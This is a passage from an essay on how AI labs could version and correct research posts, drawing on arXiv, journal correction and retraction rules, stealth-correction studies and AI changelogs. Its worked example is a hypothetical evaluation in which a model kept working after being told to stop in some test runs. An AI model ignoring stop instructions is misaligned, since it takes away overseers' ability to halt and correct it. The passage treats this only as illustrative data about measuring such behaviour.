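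The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies New York's and California's as possible prime targets. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that AI companies have asked for a single federal standard and that Congress has been considering a wider AI package. H.R. 8094 contains no clause overriding state law. But if Congress passed it together with such a clause, California's requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks could disappear with no federal equivalent to replace it.

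## What do other publishers do, and would it work for labs?

No law requires a lab to announce an edit to an ordinary research post or keep the earlier text, so a lab that wants to do this has to choose its own method. It could borrow one from arXiv, which keeps every version of a paper, from journals, which publish correction notices, or from newspapers, which add dated notes to the articles they correct.

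### arXiv keeps every version

When authors replace a paper on arXiv, the new version gets the next version number and a new date, and readers can still open the earlier versions from the paper's page. In *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv calls each public version a permanent part of the scientific record and doesn't allow anyone to remove it.

The rule also covers most of the descriptive details shown with a paper. arXiv explains in *To replace an article* that if authors could change these details without creating a new version, the changes would in effect be backdated, which would be open to abuse. Authors can still add a journal reference or DOI, or fix a mistake on the day they submit, without creating a new version.

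arXiv asks authors to describe what they changed, because otherwise readers "will generally assume the worst". A comment as short as "typos corrected" is enough. A reader who wants to know exactly which number changed therefore has to compare the two versions, but both are there to compare.

Withdrawing an arXiv paper also creates a new version, which gives the reason and has no paper to download, according to *Withdrawing an article*. The earlier versions remain readable under a banner about the withdrawal. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) used this public record to collect more than 14,000 withdrawn papers and the comments explaining the withdrawals. Nobody could do the same for lab posts, because a lab can delete a post without leaving any sign that it existed.

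### Journals publish a notice

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets minimum standards for corrections in *Corrections and Version Control*. The journal should publish a notice detailing the changes and post a new, dated version of the article. It should also archive all earlier versions and mark them as out of date, though it may choose to show them only on request.

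Other journals leave the article unchanged. According to the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO), a correction is typically a separate notice with its own DOI, the notice and the article link to each other, and the original text usually stays as it was. Readers can see both the original text and the correction, but have to read them together to know what the authors now claim.

For more serious problems, journals turn to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) advise editors to retract an article if they have clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, whether through misconduct or an honest mistake. The journal should keep the article online with a free-to-read notice that explains who retracted it and why. If only a small part is wrong, COPE prefers a correction. It advises against retracting part of an article because readers then can't tell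 which parts they can rely on.

COPE revised these guidelines in 2025 and now also tells journals to follow the practices of NISO, a standards body, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" before the title, add a watermark to the PDF and link the article and the notice to each other. The colon shows that the word is a label and not part of the title, as it could be in a dentistry paper called "Retracted Teeth". The document doesn't cover ordinary corrections, so the ICMJE standards are more useful to a lab that has found a wrong number.

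Under the 2019 guidelines, a journal's editor makes the final decision on a retraction and can retract an article even if its authors object. A lab's site has no such editor, so when a lab finds an error in its own post, the lab itself decides whether to admit it.

### Newspapers add a note

Newspapers normally correct the article itself and add a dated note explaining the error. They don't usually keep the earlier version online, so readers can see the original wording only if the note quotes it.

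Anthropic's note on its espionage page follows this model. If the corrected sentence was changed in a second way that the note doesn't mention, the note has the same weakness.

### Journals also correct papers silently

In March 2024, René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher, pointed out overlapping patterns in a figure from a 2016 paper on the blood-brain barrier. An author replied that the team was checking the original data. A month later, the figure had been replaced without a note in the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024). After Aquarius told the publisher, Elsevier, the journal issued a formal correction in July.

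In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (2024), Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues looked for similar cases. They defined a stealth correction as one or more changes to a published article without a correction note or any other sign of the change. They found some cases themselves. Others came from the social media accounts of volunteers who check papers for misconduct, or from PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published research, which they searched for phrases such as "no erratum" and "stealth".

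They found 131 affected articles, published between 2005 and 2024. Journals had changed the figures, data or text in 92 of them, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* The remaining changes were to author details, ethics or conflict-of-interest statements, and records of the editorial process. After the team began drawing attention to the cases, journals retracted 11 of the papers, restored the original version of 17, attached a warning to nine and issued a correction notice for five. So at most 42 of the 131 papers got one of these responses.

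*Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) added another 32 articles with stealth corrections, for a total of 163. Three of them were Elsevier papers with silently replaced images. Elsevier had told Retraction Watch in 2024 that it does not correct articles without a formal notice. It retracted the three papers four to twelve months after readers noticed the changes.

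In another 16, the publisher MDPI had moved articles from special issues into ordinary sections. In every case the special issue's editor was also an author. The Directory of Open Access Journals can delist a journal if too high a percentage of the articles in its special issues are by their own editors, and Aquarius and colleagues believe MDPI was lowering that percentage retroactively. MDPI says such moves aren't stealth corrections because they don't affect the scientific record. The text of the articles may well have been unchanged, but someone checking whether the journal had followed the rules would have got a different answer after the move.

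These counts can't be turned into a rate, because the method finds only changes that somebody noticed and wrote about. Aquarius and colleagues assume they have found a small minority. More than half of the first 131 articles (76) came from a single cancer journal. The study also has no data on how the frequency has changed, although Physics World's headline refers to a "growing trend". The 32 new cases don't show growth either, since the 16 special-issue moves among them were already on record in August 2024 and narrowly missed being included in the first paper. This work therefore can't show whether journals change their texts silently more or less often than AI labs do.

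Published notices can also be poor. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that some retraction notices say only that the paper has been retracted. Tom Heyman, who has studied correction notices in psychology, told the site that some corrections are presented as minor even though they may affect the conclusions.

Journals have had rules for changing published papers for years, but editors still get round them or forget them. arXiv's rule is harder to break because its software creates a new version for each revision. Aquarius and colleagues recommend that journals similarly use a submission system that publicly logs every change. A lab could set up its website to do the same, but a lab that controls the software can also switch off the log or delete entries. An outside copy therefore matters more for a lab's research than for a paper on arXiv.

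### Versions and logs already in use in AI

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, so readers can find the text that applied on a given date and compare it with a later version. It doesn't offer this for its research posts, which are also web documents that it revises. But dated copies don't explain why the text changed, and readers have to find the important changes themselves.

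The evaluator METR keeps a dated log for its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR corrected its estimates in March 2026 and recorded the correction in the log, so someone who had quoted a January estimate could learn that METR had since revised it. This is closer to what a research post needs, because the change was to a finding rather than a policy. The log doesn't preserve the whole earlier page, so the two practices would work best together.

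*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), whose authors work at the software company Red Hat, proposes that system cards include a version history with a changelog. In its invented example, users find that they can get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The chatbot's developer fixes the problem and publishes version 1.3 of the card, with a changelog entry that gives the date, the type of change, an identifier for the hazard, a summary and a list of the sections affected.

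An outsider would learn a lot from this entry, including that the change made the safeguards stronger. But the entry links to an incident report that only the company can open, and it doesn't quote the old text. The invented history also jumps from version 1.0 to 1.2 with no explanation. In a real changelog, that gap would leave readers wondering whether they had missed a change.

### Would this bury readers in notices?

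If a lab announced every fixed typo, readers would soon ignore the notices. Julia Rohrer, a psychologist who once ran a project for scientists who had lost confidence in their own findings, thinks journals can fix harmless mistakes silently. She told Retraction Watch that a journal had done this with one of her own papers after she left out her middle initial. She argued that because attention is limited, journals need clear guidelines on what to flag, as well as a complete version history.

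arXiv handles this by saving more than it announces. It keeps every version, but leaves revisions after the fifth out of its daily emails to avoid unnecessary noise. A lab could likewise save a copy after each edit and put a notice on the page only when a claim changes. The lab would still have to decide which changes are trivial, and it might get this wrong, as Meta may have done with "match or". With the old copy available, an outsider can at least check.

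### Would it stop labs publishing informal notes?

Labs publish informal notes because they are quick. A serious objection to a heavy correction procedure is that a researcher who would have to fill in a form and consult a lawyer before fixing a number may decide not to publish the note at all.

*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) makes the opposite argument about scientific papers. Software developers routinely fix bugs and nobody thinks less of them, but an error in a paper can badly damage a career. According to the essay, this is because there is no routine way to publish a corrected version, which makes mistakes damaging to admit and gives people a reason to hide them. The essay gives no measurements to support this, and an error in a paper may also be embarrassing because other people have relied on it. Still, each revision would probably be less awkward if a lab numbered the versions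 of all its posts and revised them often.

Recording a correction can take little work. An arXiv author writes one line about what changed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect engineers to see a detailed system card as a burden, and suggest generating most of it automatically. Software can likewise save a post's old text, add the date and mark the differences, so the researcher only has to explain the error. A lab could also copy arXiv's same-day exception and let authors fix slips for a few hours after publication without a new version number. For a widely read post, that exception should cover only spelling and layout, because journalists may quote a wrong figure within hours.

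### What about text that has to disappear?

If a lab edits a post to remove personal information or details that help people do something dangerous, keeping the old version online would defeat the purpose of the edit.

COPE allows journal editors to remove an article in extremely limited cases, for example if it violates someone's privacy or might pose a serious risk to public health. The title and authors' names stay, with a notice explaining why the text was removed. NISO recommends keeping a shortened PDF without the abstract or main text. Cambridge University Press makes similar exceptions and says it will try to keep as much descriptive information as possible.

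A lab could do the same for a single paragraph. The changelog would record that the lab had removed instructions for getting round a safeguard, without quoting them. Similarly, Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish the system's design, the test methods and a general account of the hazards, but share the exact prompts that defeat the safeguards only with trusted people.

A lab could also use this exception to hide an embarrassing result, and the public couldn't check because the evidence would be gone. Keeping the full text outside the company, for example in a repository with restricted access, would help. arXiv would be a poor choice for a post that might need to be taken down, since authors can't completely remove a paper once arXiv has announced it.

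### Would old versions keep errors alive?

A search engine might send a reader to the old page, or someone might cite it by mistake. Bakker (2025) reports in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. Labels evidently don't stop people from citing bad work, though some who didn't acknowledge the retraction may have relied on unlabeled copies.

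Deleting the old version wouldn't stop an error from spreading, because people repeat what they have already read or downloaded. Anthropic's original request rate kept circulating long after the company had replaced it on the espionage page. If the old page is gone, a reader who finds the figure elsewhere will find it harder to learn where it came from and that it was wrong.

A clear warning on the old copy does more good. When authors withdraw a paper from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, the server stamps "Withdrawn" on the PDFs of all earlier versions (bioRxiv, *Preprint withdrawals*, 2023). The paper's DOI then leads to a statement explaining why it was withdrawn. Anyone who later downloads an old PDF will see the warning even if they never return to the page. A lab could also ask search engines to leave old versions out of their results.

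### A minimal practice for a lab post

A lab could cover most of this with five habits:

- Give each post a version number, such as 1.0, and show it at the top.
- Show the date of the last edit beside the publication date.
- Keep a changelog that quotes the old and new wording of every changed claim and gives the reason. Spelling and layout fixes can share one line.
- Keep each old version at its own address, with a link to the newest.
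- Deposit a copy of each version with an outside repository, so that the lab can't change the record alone.

Anthropic already publishes redlines for some revisions of its scaling policy, so the changelog would not be a new idea for every lab.

Suppose a lab publishes a post on 2 March 2026 about whether its model stops when told to. In 60 of 500 test runs (12%), the model carried on. Its predecessor carried on in 35 of 500 (7%), and the lab concludes that the new model is worse at stopping. In April, an outside reader finds a bug in the grading script, which had counted 20 runs as failures although the model had stopped. The correct figure is 40 of 500 (8%). The lab also regrades the older model's runs and finds no change.

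With 500 runs each, the gap between 12% and 7% is larger than chance would usually produce, but the gap between 8% and 7% is not. The bug therefore undermines the conclusion as well as the number. ICMJE calls for an ordinary correction to a calculation error if the conclusions still hold. If they change substantially, a journal can consider retracting the article and publishing a corrected one. For a short lab post, a new major version with a prominent notice serves much the same purpose, so the lab calls the corrected text 2.0 rather than 1.1.

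The notice at the top of the post could read:

> Version 2.0. Published 2 March 2026, last edited 20 April 2026. Correction: we originally reported that in 12% of runs the model kept working after being told to stop. The correct figure is 8%. We no longer conclude that the model is worse at stopping than its predecessor. See the changelog for details, or read version 1.0.

The changelog entry would give the reason and the exact wording:

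> Version 2.0, 20 April 2026. A bug in our grading script counted 20 runs as failures even though the model had stopped. An outside reader reported it. We regraded all 1,000 runs, and the predecessor's result did not change.

| Part of the post | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "The model kept working in 12% of runs." | "The model kept working in 8% of runs." |
| Results | "60 of 500 runs" | "40 of 500 runs" |
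| Conclusion | "The new model is worse at stopping than its predecessor (7%)." | "We found no clear difference from its predecessor (7%)." |

If a lab listed only the first two changes, it would have corrected the number honestly, but readers would have to find out for themselves that the conclusion was gone.

Version 1.0 would keep its original text, including the 12%, under a banner that stays visible as the reader scrolls:

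> You are reading version 1.0, which we replaced with version 2.0 on 20 April 2026. The 12% figure and the conclusion based on it are wrong because of a grading bug. The correct figure is 8%.

The PDF of version 1.0 on the lab's site would carry the same warning on every page. The copy in the outside repository should stay exactly as the lab deposited it, so that its hash still matches the file people downloaded in March. The warning for that copy should go in the repository's description.

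None of this reaches someone who quoted the 12% in March and never came back. NISO asks publishers of retracted papers to notify, where feasible, those responsible for related work, such as a review that uses the paper's data. The lab could also notify people it knows have built on the result. It might miss most of the others, but anyone who checks the citation would find the correction.
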